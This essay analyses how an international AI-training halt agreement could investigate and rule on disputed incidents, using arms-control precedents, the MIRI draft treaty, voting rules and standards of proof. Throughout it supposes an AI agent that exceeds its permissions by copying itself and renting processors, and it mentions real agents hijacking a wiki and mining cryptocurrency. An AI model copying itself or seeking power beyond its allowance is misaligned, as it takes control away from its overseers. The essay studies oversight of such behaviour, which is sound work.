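Late in 2018 American officials finally described their evidence. They said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each test could look lawful, but together they indicated a banned missile. Similarly, a laboratory might allow an AI agent to rent processors and to make backups, and the agent might use both permissions to run a second copy of itself, which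 nobody had approved.

In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty, meaning a breach serious enough to justify suspending it (U.S. State Department, 2018). The treaty ended in August 2019 with Russia still denying the charge, and no neutral body ever ruled on the dispute. Unlike Gorbachev, President Putin was not seeking a new agreement that required him to concede the point. Washington also had a separate reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned. An accuser content to see an agreement collapse has less reason to share its evidence.

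### The Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there, which would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the area. In March 1980, the news agency Tass dismissed the American charge in an article titled "A Germ of Lying", according to the National Security Archive.

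The convention had no inspectors. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Experts drew opposite conclusions from how long the outbreak had lasted. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who examined the evidence for the CIA in 1980, recalled in Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* that textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days. New cases had appeared for about six weeks, which did not seem to fit a single release of spores. Others thought the outbreak had lasted too long to be caused by tainted meat, which the authorities could have withdrawn quickly, an argument made in The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. The textbook figure was misleading, because inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. Scientists know much less about AI agents than they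 knew about anthrax in 1980, so a technical body should be wary of ruling out an explanation because it conflicts with the usual pattern.

Meselson had also noticed that four affected villages lay in a straight line, and he thought there might be a highway. In 1988 a Soviet scientist, Pyotr Burgasov, brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States, and several Western scientists found his account persuasive.

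After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility for the outbreak and let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk. In 1992 they interviewed victims' families and worked out where people had been when they fell ill. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown that way shortly before the outbreak. They concluded that the site had released the anthrax spores.

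They did this without entering the laboratory. PBS reported that Western inspectors had never been allowed to visit it, though a former senior official of the Soviet programme said workers had forgotten to replace a filter. The decisive records were those of the victims' locations and the wind direction. Some Russian officials still hold to the tainted-meat story, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World*.

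### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker, 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). Soviet-backed forces had allegedly used them against Hmong villages in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia. The evidence included leaves with yellow spots, on which some laboratory tests found the toxins, and refugees' accounts of a sticky yellow rain.

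The Soviet Union denied the charge, and independent scientists, including Meselson, argued that the yellow spots were bee faeces. The spots were full of pollen, an unlikely means of spreading a poison, and the grains were hollow, as they are after honeybees digest them. Spotted leaves also did not have significantly higher concentrations of the toxins than plants elsewhere in the region, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. In 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee expert, were walking in a Thai forest when bees overhead defecated on them for five minutes. The shower left about 200 yellow spots per square metre, according to a newspaper report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*.

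Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues pointed out that nobody had produced a medically authenticated victim or a single chemical munition. A UN investigation was inconclusive. Bee droppings explain the yellow samples well, but they do not rule out an attack of some kind in Laos or Cambodia. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, nevertheless called the allegation discredited. The US government never withdrew it, according to an article in the Meselson Archive.

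The accusers took the toxins as a sign of attack before establishing how common they were on ordinary leaves. An AI investigation could make the same mistake with the leftover access key. Before counting it as evidence of power-seeking, the technical body should find out how many agents on harmless tasks leave keys behind.

Meselson doubted the American charge in both cases. He was right about yellow rain but wrong about Sverdlovsk until he could go there. A government that chose an expert based on one case could therefore easily have misjudged the other.

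### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests a year earlier. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, which Russia denied, demanding an apology. In public, the American government called it a "seismic event with explosive characteristics". Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, called it "an ordinary earthquake", the Arms Control Association reported.

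The suspicion had some basis. Russia was carrying out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site at about the same time, and analysts connected them with the seismic event, which had occurred in roughly the same region. A sensitive seismic station in Norway might have identified a small event from its high-frequency waves, but it had no data for that day.

Other stations had recorded the tremor. Ringdal (1997), working in Norway, quickly placed it under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. Seismologists could also compare the tremor's pressure and shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards and produces mostly pressure waves, while in an earthquake rock slips sideways, which produces stronger shear waves. By this measure the tremor looked like an earthquake. FAS reported a strong consensus among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada soon after the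 story leaked.

The American government took longer. On 4 November, after a panel of outside experts had reviewed the evidence, the CIA announced that the tremor was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the experiments at the site. The panel could not say with certainty whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) suggests that the delay was hard to justify given what was known about the location. A commentary in *Nature*, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), also criticised the American agencies but praised the monitoring.

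The panel did not need to choose between the remaining explanations, because only a nuclear explosion would have broken the test ban. A technical body might likewise be able to rule out power-seeking without deciding whether a careless instruction or a misconfigured test caused the agent's behavior.

### Cuba's complaint of 1997

Late in 1996 Cuba noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-damaging insect. It linked the outbreak to an American aircraft that had crossed the island with permission on 21 October on its way to Grand Cayman. The plane was normally used to spray drug crops. In April 1997 Cuba formally accused the United States of biological warfare, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). American officials answered that the plane carried no spraying equipment and had extra fuel in the tanks normally used for pesticide. An entomologist told the Los Angeles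 Times (1997) that the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean and Central America, so it could have arrived on its own.

Cuba asked Russia to call a formal consultative meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. Zanders and Hart's *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* noted that no state had used a procedure of this kind since the convention entered into force in 1975. The meeting took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997).

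The delegates saw no need at that stage for a field investigation. They left the complaint to diplomats from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, who reached no definite conclusion either. A field visit might have revealed little by then, because ten months had passed since the flight and finding the insect in Cuban fields could not show how the first ones had arrived. The parties were also disputing whether the convention covered the use of insects as weapons, which was unclear.

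Schlein (1997), in *Cuba / US Biological*, reported for VOA that the meeting on Cuba's biological-warfare complaint had ended inconclusively. A day later, Farmers Weekly's *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997) reported that the same meeting had rejected the complaint. If an adjudicator under a halt agreement cannot reach a conclusion, it should publish a statement that neither state can present as a ruling in its favour.

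### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in September 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. An OPCW mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint OPCW–UN team to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian armed forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In November 2017 the Council failed to agree to renew the team's mandate, and its work stopped.

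States that wanted the investigation to continue turned to the OPCW, where no government has a veto. In spring 2018, 65 states, a third of the membership, requested a special session. That June, the session directed the OPCW's own staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed only a two-thirds majority, so it passed despite Syrian and Russian objections. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) gives this history.

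The mandate covers only Syria. According to Fernando Arias, then Director-General, a general power to identify perpetrators in any country was "out of the question" in 2018, and the member states would have to decide about other countries case by case. The majority was thus willing to create an investigator once it knew which country the investigator would examine. Such a majority would be far harder to form after an incident in the United States or China, so a halt agreement has to include the power to investigate in its original text.

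In its first report, issued in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine in March 2017 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog*). Syria dismissed a second report as "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation (Salih, 2026, *سوريا تسلم منظمة "حظر الكيميائي" 60 ألف وثيقة وتسهل زيارة 32 موقعا*).

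The best-known case concerned Douma, a town near Damascus, where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia repeatedly suggested that the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, had staged the attack, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Result of the OPCW investigation* (2023). Syria refused to let investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the sites, so they used 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, satellite images, test drops of cylinders and computer models of how the gas had spread. In January 2023 they reported "reasonable grounds to believe", a standard well short of certainty, that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings.

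The team also investigated the alternative explanations that Syria and other states proposed, and found no concrete information to support them. The OPCW (2023) stressed that the team was not a court and that only the member states could make a final finding of non-compliance. Russia rejected the result, and neither Russia nor Syria accepted the team's authority to investigate.

The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised the OPCW full access. The team's next report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, was its first with Syrian cooperation. The investigators considered whether someone had staged the attack, either by releasing a real chemical and planting an old cylinder or by having actors play the victims without releasing anything. Experts simulated more than 40,000 possible paths for the cylinder, and the team again concluded that there were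 reasonable grounds to blame a Syrian helicopter.

The new government gave the team documents about the incident and let it question officials, but the investigators never visited the valley. The OPCW (2026) reports that security and logistics prevented a visit before they finished, and that they judged a visit would have added little after so many years and so much damage.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, along with materials and equipment. In June Syria added a production facility and two storage sites to its declaration, and by October it had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical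 stockpile purge* (2026)). The bombs were unfilled. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that they thought was connected with chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* reported that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration were still open in September.

Britain told the Security Council that the finds disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. They make his government's denials less credible, but they do not establish which helicopter flew over Douma. Syria's present government also has an interest in blaming the old one, and has 18 suspects in custody. The weapons and original documents therefore deserve more weight than the present government's statements.

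### What settled the disputes, and how long it took

| Dispute | Benign reading | Who could decide | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Space tracking | The two parties | Soviet admission | 6 years |
| 9M729 | Range within the limit | The two parties | Nothing | 5 years to the treaty's end |
| Sverdlovsk | Tainted meat | The Security Council, subject to a Soviet veto | Russian admission and access to the city | About 13 years to the admission, 15 to the published study |
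| Yellow rain | Bee droppings | Nobody with power to bind both sides | New physical evidence, though Washington never conceded | About 3 years to the observation in Thailand |
| Novaya Zemlya | Earthquake | Each government for itself | Seismic records from several countries | 11 weeks |
| Cuba | Natural spread | A meeting of the parties | Nothing | Under a year, without a conclusion |
| Douma | Staged by rescuers | OPCW staff on the facts, member states on the breach | Samples, witnesses and modelling, though Russia never conceded | Almost 5 years |

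These cases are well known, so they probably lasted longer than ordinary disputes do. Governments settle many small questions quietly, as they did in the Standing Consultative Commission. But a complaint that could halt AI training worldwide would be more like the well-known cases.

The admissions came when the accused government wanted something else, or after a new leader had replaced the people responsible. An adjudicator cannot control when either happens. Access helped in Sverdlovsk because families could still describe where the victims had been, but at Kafr Zeita it came too late to add much. The quickest answer came from physical records that neither government controlled and that experts in several countries could check independently.

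A dispute over an AI incident could hardly be left unresolved for years, as these were. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build and did little harm while diplomats argued over it, and the anthrax cloud at Sverdlovsk had dispersed long before anyone in Washington heard of it. An AI agent that had copied itself might still be running while the two states argued, and much of the evidence could be gone long before a government fell or changed its position.

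Novaya Zemlya is the most useful of these precedents because a dispute lasting a few weeks might be bearable. Its speed depended on seismometers that were already running on 16 August in countries outside the dispute. In the hypothetical case, the processor company's bills and the sealed logs could serve the same purpose, but only if the agreement had required someone outside State A and State B to hold copies before the agent started its task.

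## Who would classify the incident

Even if a neutral party held copies of every bill and log, someone would still have to decide whether the incident was power-seeking. A halt agreement could give that decision to the host state, a joint commission of the United States and China, an international technical body, a political council or a court. None of them could force either country to stop training.

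| Decider | What it would know | How fast it could act | Who could block it | Why the losing state might obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Almost everything about its laboratory, little about State B's server | Days | Nobody outside | State B would have little reason to |
| Bilateral commission | Whatever the two governments share | Days if they agree, years if they don't | Either government | It has already consented |
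| Technical body | Whatever the access rules let it collect | Weeks | A host state that withholds records, or a council with a veto | The evidence may persuade it |
| Political council | The experts' report and members' own intelligence | Days or weeks with fixed deadlines | Any member under consensus, otherwise a large enough minority | Other states would press it, and would halt too |
| Court or arbitrators | What the parties submit | Usually years | A state that has not accepted its authority | It wants others to keep their legal commitments |

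### The host state or the two governments together

State A could classify the incident first, because its officials can question the engineers and read the logs without asking anyone abroad. But State B would have no reason to trust a verdict that the incident was harmless, even if it were correct. OpenAI decided that its agents' hijacking of a German wiki was not a security incident, and a government with a training programme to protect could be just as lenient with itself.

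An admission by State A would be more credible than a denial, but someone else would still need to check it, in case State A had fallen behind and wanted to halt its rivals' training.

A joint commission could combine the laboratory's records with those from the server. If both governments agreed on a finding, they would probably act on it. As Scher and colleagues note, the INF and START treaties also left verification to the parties. But either government could block a decision, as the Soviet Union did for years over Krasnoyarsk. A worldwide halt would also bind countries that had no seat on the commission.

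### The MIRI draft and its two vetoes

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would create something much like a bilateral commission with a permanent staff. Under Article III, an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China would oversee a Coalition Technical Body. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the Director-General early. It could invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

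The Council could take no initiative without consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has a veto, so the Council resembles the Board only slightly, although Scher and colleagues write that it emulates the Board.

Article XI sets out how the Council would handle a complaint.

1. The complaining state notifies the accused state, the Director-General and the Council.
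2. The accused state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which the drafters shortened because digital developments can spread so quickly.
3. If the answer does not resolve the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate it. The Council can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
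4. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures.

These deadlines bind only the accused state. The Council has none, so a complaint could remain there indefinitely.

Article XI is also designed for breaches. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and the Council would rule on violations of that cap or of the supporting rules on chips, research and whistleblowers. Power-seeking by an agent would not in itself be a violation. In the hypothetical case, State B could raise the rented processors as an "ambiguous situation", but State A could truthfully reply within five days that it had trained the agent within the limit, leaving the Council nothing to rule on.

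One clause in Article IV comes closer to providing a trigger. The technical body would monitor training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", without anyone having to prove a breach. But the clause covers what monitors see during training, so it would not obviously apply to an agent doing research for a laboratory. Either Council member could also veto the pause.

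The Director-General could also tighten the limits on computing power immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A low enough limit would amount to a short halt ordered by an expert, but the draft does not make clear whether one member could veto the change within the 30 days.

Suppose negotiators extended Article XI to incidents, and State A and State B were the Council's two members. A finding and an Article X challenge inspection would then both need State A's vote, so State A could prevent the Council from collecting the evidence as well as from ruling on the incident.

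The draft has no clause requiring an accused member to stand aside, and adding one would not help a Council of two. If State A could not vote, State B would decide its own complaint alone, and if neither could vote, nobody could decide it. Admitting more members would solve this only if the Council also gave up consensus, because otherwise each new member would have a veto too.

The procedure would work better for an incident in a third country, because the accused state would have no vote. It would therefore be weakest against the United States and China, the most likely host states.

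The drafters accept this arrangement because no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and powerful states will join only if it suits their security interests. This argument is serious because a council that could outvote either country might never be created. State B could also reach its own conclusions without the Council's permission, under the draft's provision for independent verification.

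State A might not always use its veto. If its own laboratory had lost control of an agent, its government could be the first to want a halt. But the veto would matter most when State A sincerely believed the incident was benign and State B disagreed. The agreement would then offer State B little except the right to act on its own under Article XII.

If a finding that an incident was power-seeking requires consensus, training continues when the parties disagree. The draft sets the opposite default for new training runs above 10²² operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve such a run in writing before it starts, so either country can block it by withholding approval. Negotiators could apply the same rule after an incident by requiring both governments to approve further runs of the type that produced the agent. State B could abuse this rule to hold State A back,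 although State A could do the same after an incident in State B.

### A network of safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving experts more power. Its proposed treaty would require developers above a computing threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

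This would suit a disputed incident better than Article XI in one respect, because an unacceptable risk can arise without a breach. Some of the staff are also already in place. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

China is not on that list and would probably regard a network of these members as an American alliance. Most of the institutes are also arms of governments. If an American laboratory's agent caused the incident, the American institute would know the most about it but would be part of the host state. An institute may even have caused the incident, as AISI partly did in its cybersecurity exercise.

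Even if scientists made the decision instead of diplomats, a network would still need a rule for disagreements among its members. If any one institute could order a pause, State B's institute could stop State A's laboratories. State A's institute could veto the pause if all of them had to agree.

The institutes' tests would not settle the matter either. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating AI models is an immature science, and AISI has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The proposal also discusses a suggestion by another researcher, Righetti, that testers first work out what result would persuade policymakers to pause development, then design a test that could produce it. State A and State B could do this for power-seeking before any incident, by agreeing on which reruns of an agent would convince them both.

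Existing treaties give technical staff less authority than this. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, the staff would collect and analyse data from seismometers and other sensors. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty, the staff are "not empowered to recommend or state any conclusions" about whether a state has complied. Governments that refused to let seismologists declare a tremor a nuclear explosion are unlikely to let AI researchers stop an industry on their own authority.

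### How councils vote when states split

A larger political council could bar State A and State B from voting and still have enough members to decide, as the test-ban treaty would. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), which reprints the treaty, describes an Executive Council of 51 states, elected from six regions. When one state asks for an inspection of another, both may join the discussion but neither may vote. The council has 96 hours to decide, and the inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request.

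Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and they continue unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them. The accused state's allies would therefore struggle to end an inspection, although they can prevent one fairly easily.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections hard to block. Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the council's members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accusing and accused states take no part in the decision.

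The hypothetical case shows how much these rules matter. Suppose State A and State B sit on a 51-member council but cannot vote on State B's complaint. Of the other 49 members, 28 want to proceed, 12 object and nine abstain.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | The 12 objectors block it |
| Simple majority of those voting, as on the IAEA's Board | 21 of 40 | It goes ahead |
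| Two-thirds of those voting, as in the chemical weapons conference of all members | 27 of 40 | It goes ahead |
| Test-ban rule for starting an inspection | 30 in favour | It fails by two votes |
| Two-thirds of all members, the test-ban council's usual rule on matters of substance | 34 in favour | It fails by six votes |
| Chemical weapons rule for challenge inspections | 39 to stop it | It goes ahead |

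Each state has the same opinion in every row, but the effect of the nine abstentions depends on the voting rule. Under the test-ban rule, an abstention counts as much as a vote against, so State A need only persuade nervous governments to abstain. Many would be glad to, particularly if they depended on State A for chips or trade. The Trench explains that abstentions are not counted in votes of the full chemical weapons conference. Under the rule for challenge inspections, abstentions help State B.

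Many states do stay out of such disputes. In November 2018, a few months after OPCW members had empowered the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, they voted on a Russian-backed proposal to curb the organisation's powers. The Moscow Times (2018) reported 30 votes in favour and 82 against. The other 81 of the 193 members abstained or were absent. The 82 opponents made up 73% of those voting but only 42% of the membership. If a finding of power-seeking had been supported by 82 votes to 30, it would have had a two-thirds majority of the votes cast but fallen 47 votes short of two-thirds of all members.

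A halt agreement should probably set different voting rules for opening an inquiry and making a finding. Logs can disappear while diplomats look for votes, so an inquiry should start unless a large majority votes to stop it. Using the same rule for the finding would be reckless, because 11 of the 49 voting members in the council of 51 could then prevent the others from stopping a worldwide halt.

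A rule that makes inquiries easy to start also makes them easier to abuse. The test-ban council could respond to a frivolous request by charging the requesting state for the preparations, suspending its right to request inspections, or barring it from the council for a time. Those penalties would suit a halt agreement too, but should not apply to a state that was honestly mistaken.

Even a favourable voting rule is useless if no state requests an inspection. No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, when the OPCW council's agenda included a report on the staff's readiness to conduct one (OPCW 2025). In 2018, the United States led missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites instead of requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats disarmament specialist Paul Walker's question of why Washington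 had not used the procedure if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. One possible reason is that a request reveals what the accuser knows, and an inspection that finds nothing strengthens the accused. State B would face the same risks, so the technical body should be able to open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint.

### Courts and arbitrators

Judges would be the most independent of the five deciders, and the only ones who routinely have to give reasons. But they would depend on experts to explain the logs, and cases between states usually take years. They would also need State A's consent, which it would be unlikely to give after an incident if it expected to lose. The test-ban treaty, for example, lets states refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent" (text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect).

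States could consent to arbitration when they joined the agreement, and choose arbitrators who work to a deadline. Arbitrators at the Olympic Games aim to settle disputes within 24 hours. This would deal with delay, but not with a powerful state that ignored the result. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a 2016 award against its claims in the South China Sea. Both governments denied that the tribunals had authority to decide the matter.

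A court would be more useful for clarifying vague terms before an incident. A body like the Standing Consultative Commission could do this too, but judges could give an answer even if the two governments disagreed. After an incident, judges could also check whether a council had followed its own procedure, without reopening the technical evidence.

### Experts on the facts, states on the consequences

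Alternatively, experts could make the factual finding and states could vote only on what to do about it. The test-ban and chemical weapons treaties partly separate these roles. Inspectors report the facts and how much access they had, but the council decides both whether the state complied and how to respond.

A halt agreement could take the first decision away from the council. A panel would answer a fixed list of factual questions, such as which written permissions covered the agent's copying of files. The agreement would specify in advance which answers met the trigger. States would then vote on the scope and length of the halt.

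The main advantage of the hybrid is that a government could accept the panel's finding about what the agent did and still openly oppose a long halt because of its economic cost. If one vote settles both matters, a state that fears that cost has a reason to dispute the evidence.

The line between the expert panel's role and the council's would be less clear if nobody had written down whether the agent could copy files abroad. Someone would have to judge what counts as permission, as well as read the logs, to decide whether its task implicitly allowed this. The council should decide such cases by voting on the experts' report. If the panel decided them too, a few unelected specialists could effectively trigger a worldwide halt by interpreting an ambiguous instruction.

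Critics of the hybrid usually object that states would fight over the appointments instead, and they probably would. In 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, OPCW members also voted Russia off their Executive Council for the first time and elected Ukraine to one of the three contested Eastern European seats. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block any candidate for Director-General, and an incumbent seeking a second term would need the support of both.

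It would still be better for State A and State B to argue over the panel before an incident, when neither knows which of them will be the host state in the first case. Each could strike a few names from a long list, and the technical body could draw the panel by lot from the rest, leaving out citizens of both states. The test-ban treaty already takes some choices away from governments by rotating one council seat in each region alphabetically. It also forbids staff to take instructions from any government and lets inspectors who disagree attach their own observations to a report. In an AI case, a dissent would usefully show whether the experts disagreed about what the logs recorded or about how to interpret them.

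Finding neutral experts would be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that around 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Many competent people work outside the companies, but few of them have worked with the newest models, and many of those who have are American or Chinese or own shares in a laboratory. A panel might need to question such people as witnesses without letting them vote.

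Even if the panel is chosen in advance, the United States and China might agree on experts who are reluctant to classify any incident as power-seeking, because both countries have large laboratories. Other countries would share the danger from a runaway agent but have less to lose from a halt, so they should nominate some of the experts, and neither the United States nor China should be able to reject all of their candidates.

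## What standard and burden of proof could apply

Neutral experts could agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough for a finding. The halt agreement therefore needs a standard of proof, and a burden of proof for cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. International law has several standards, which require very different amounts of evidence.

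### Four standards, from weakest to strongest

The weakest candidate standard is in Article XII of the MIRI draft, which allows a state to take "protective actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is engaged in, or about to begin, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not define "credible evidence". On an ordinary reading, evidence is credible if a reasonable person would take it seriously, even if other evidence points the other way. The state that wants to act judges the evidence for itself, and the Executive Council reviews the action. The state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but not its evidence.

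Protective actions can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Yet Article XI sets no standard for the Council's finding of a violation, which may lead only to extra monitoring. The drafters presumably thought that a state facing an imminent catastrophe could not wait for proof, and they present protective actions as a last resort. That reasoning does not apply to a finding that could stop training everywhere for years. Article X uses a similar phrase, "credible information", as the condition for a challenge inspection. A weak standard suits inspections better because a mistaken one does little harm.

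"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a somewhat stronger standard. The chemical weapons investigators used it for their conclusion about Douma, but the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used nearly the same words at a much earlier stage. Its judges could issue an international arrest warrant if they found reasonable grounds for believing that the accused had committed one of the crimes charged. The International Court of Justice (2007) noted in its Bosnian genocide judgment that the accused generally took no part at that stage. If drafters use the phrase for a finding of power-seeking, they should also require the technical body to investigate every serious benign explanation, as the Douma investigators did with the rival explanations.

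Under the balance of probabilities standard, a claim succeeds if it is more likely to be true than false. Bosnia asked for this standard when it sued Serbia over the genocide, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty rather than prosecuting a crime. In a disputed AI incident, State B could show that power-seeking was the likeliest of the six possible explanations and still lose, because the other five combined could be more likely.

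Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt, and the Court chose a standard much closer to Serbia's position. For charges of exceptional gravity, it required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for the acts. For the lesser charges of failing to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to their seriousness. The Court did not hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide, but it found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie reported in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (2007).

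The Court based its strictest standard on the gravity of the charge. A finding of power-seeking does not accuse any state of anything, so that reason mostly doesn't apply. The remaining reason to demand strong proof is the harm a mistaken halt would do, which drafters have to weigh against the harm of missing a real case.

Under any standard of proof, an adjudicator also has to decide how much weight to give each document. The International Court of Justice is cautious about evidence prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. By that approach, a sealed log should count for more than a report the laboratory writes after State B complains. The Court also gives particular attention to evidence in which a state's representatives acknowledge facts unfavourable to that state. Such admissions are less useful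 for deciding whether a halt has been triggered, because State A might want a halt, and the facts it admits would then not be unfavourable to it.

### The act, the permission and the aim

A standard of proof is of little use until the drafters specify what someone has to prove. They could require proof of up to three things: that the agent carried out the act, that nobody had authorised it, and that the agent had a particular aim.

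The law of genocide shows how much difference the third can make. The Genocide Convention lists acts, such as killing members of a group, and also requires an intent to destroy the group as such. Killing must be deliberate to count, but even deliberately killing people because they belong to the group is not enough without that further intent. Soldiers who want to drive a group out of a region may commit the same acts as soldiers who want to destroy the group. The Court wrote that judges must take "great care" before they find such an intent in the facts.

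Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities was enough to prove genocidal intent. The International Court of Justice disagreed, because it would accept a pattern as proof of that intent only if the pattern could point to nothing else. Few patterns in an AI agent's behaviour would pass that test, because agents with different goals often take the same intermediate steps (instrumental convergence).

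An adjudicator could ask whether an agent did something on purpose or stumbled into it, as Alibaba's ROME might have stumbled into mining cryptocurrency. The sequence of commands will often help answer that. A similar question is whether the agent did it to gain or keep power. The only evidence on this may be written reasoning and reruns, both of which can mislead.

If drafters reused the words "aimed at" from Article XII, they would bring this problem into the trigger. The words cause less trouble in Article XII because a secret project to build superintelligence has human managers, and investigators can look for its aim in budgets, orders and memos.

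Each extra element also makes the whole case harder to prove. Suppose the evidence makes each of the three elements 75% likely, and the elements are independent. The probability that all three are true is 0.75³, or about 42%. State B would have proved each element on the balance of probabilities, but its case as a whole would be more likely wrong than right. If the trigger did not require an aim, the probability that both remaining elements are true would be about 56%. The real figures would be higher because the elements are not independent in practice, since an agent that aims to gain power is more likely to exceed its permissions. Drafters should still specify whether the standard applies to each element or to the case as a whole.

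The broad definition of power-seeking requires proof only that the agent committed the act and lacked permission. Agents often exceed their permissions, however, and a worldwide halt over something as minor as a forgotten password would be disproportionate. Requiring a minimum level of seriousness, such as access to systems outside the laboratory, would address this better than requiring proof of aim, because investigators can determine what an agent gained far more reliably than why it wanted it.

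### The mines in the Corfu Channel

Even the act can be hard to prove if the records are in another country. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first case between states. On 22 October 1946, mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu damaged two British destroyers and killed sailors. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a recently laid minefield there.

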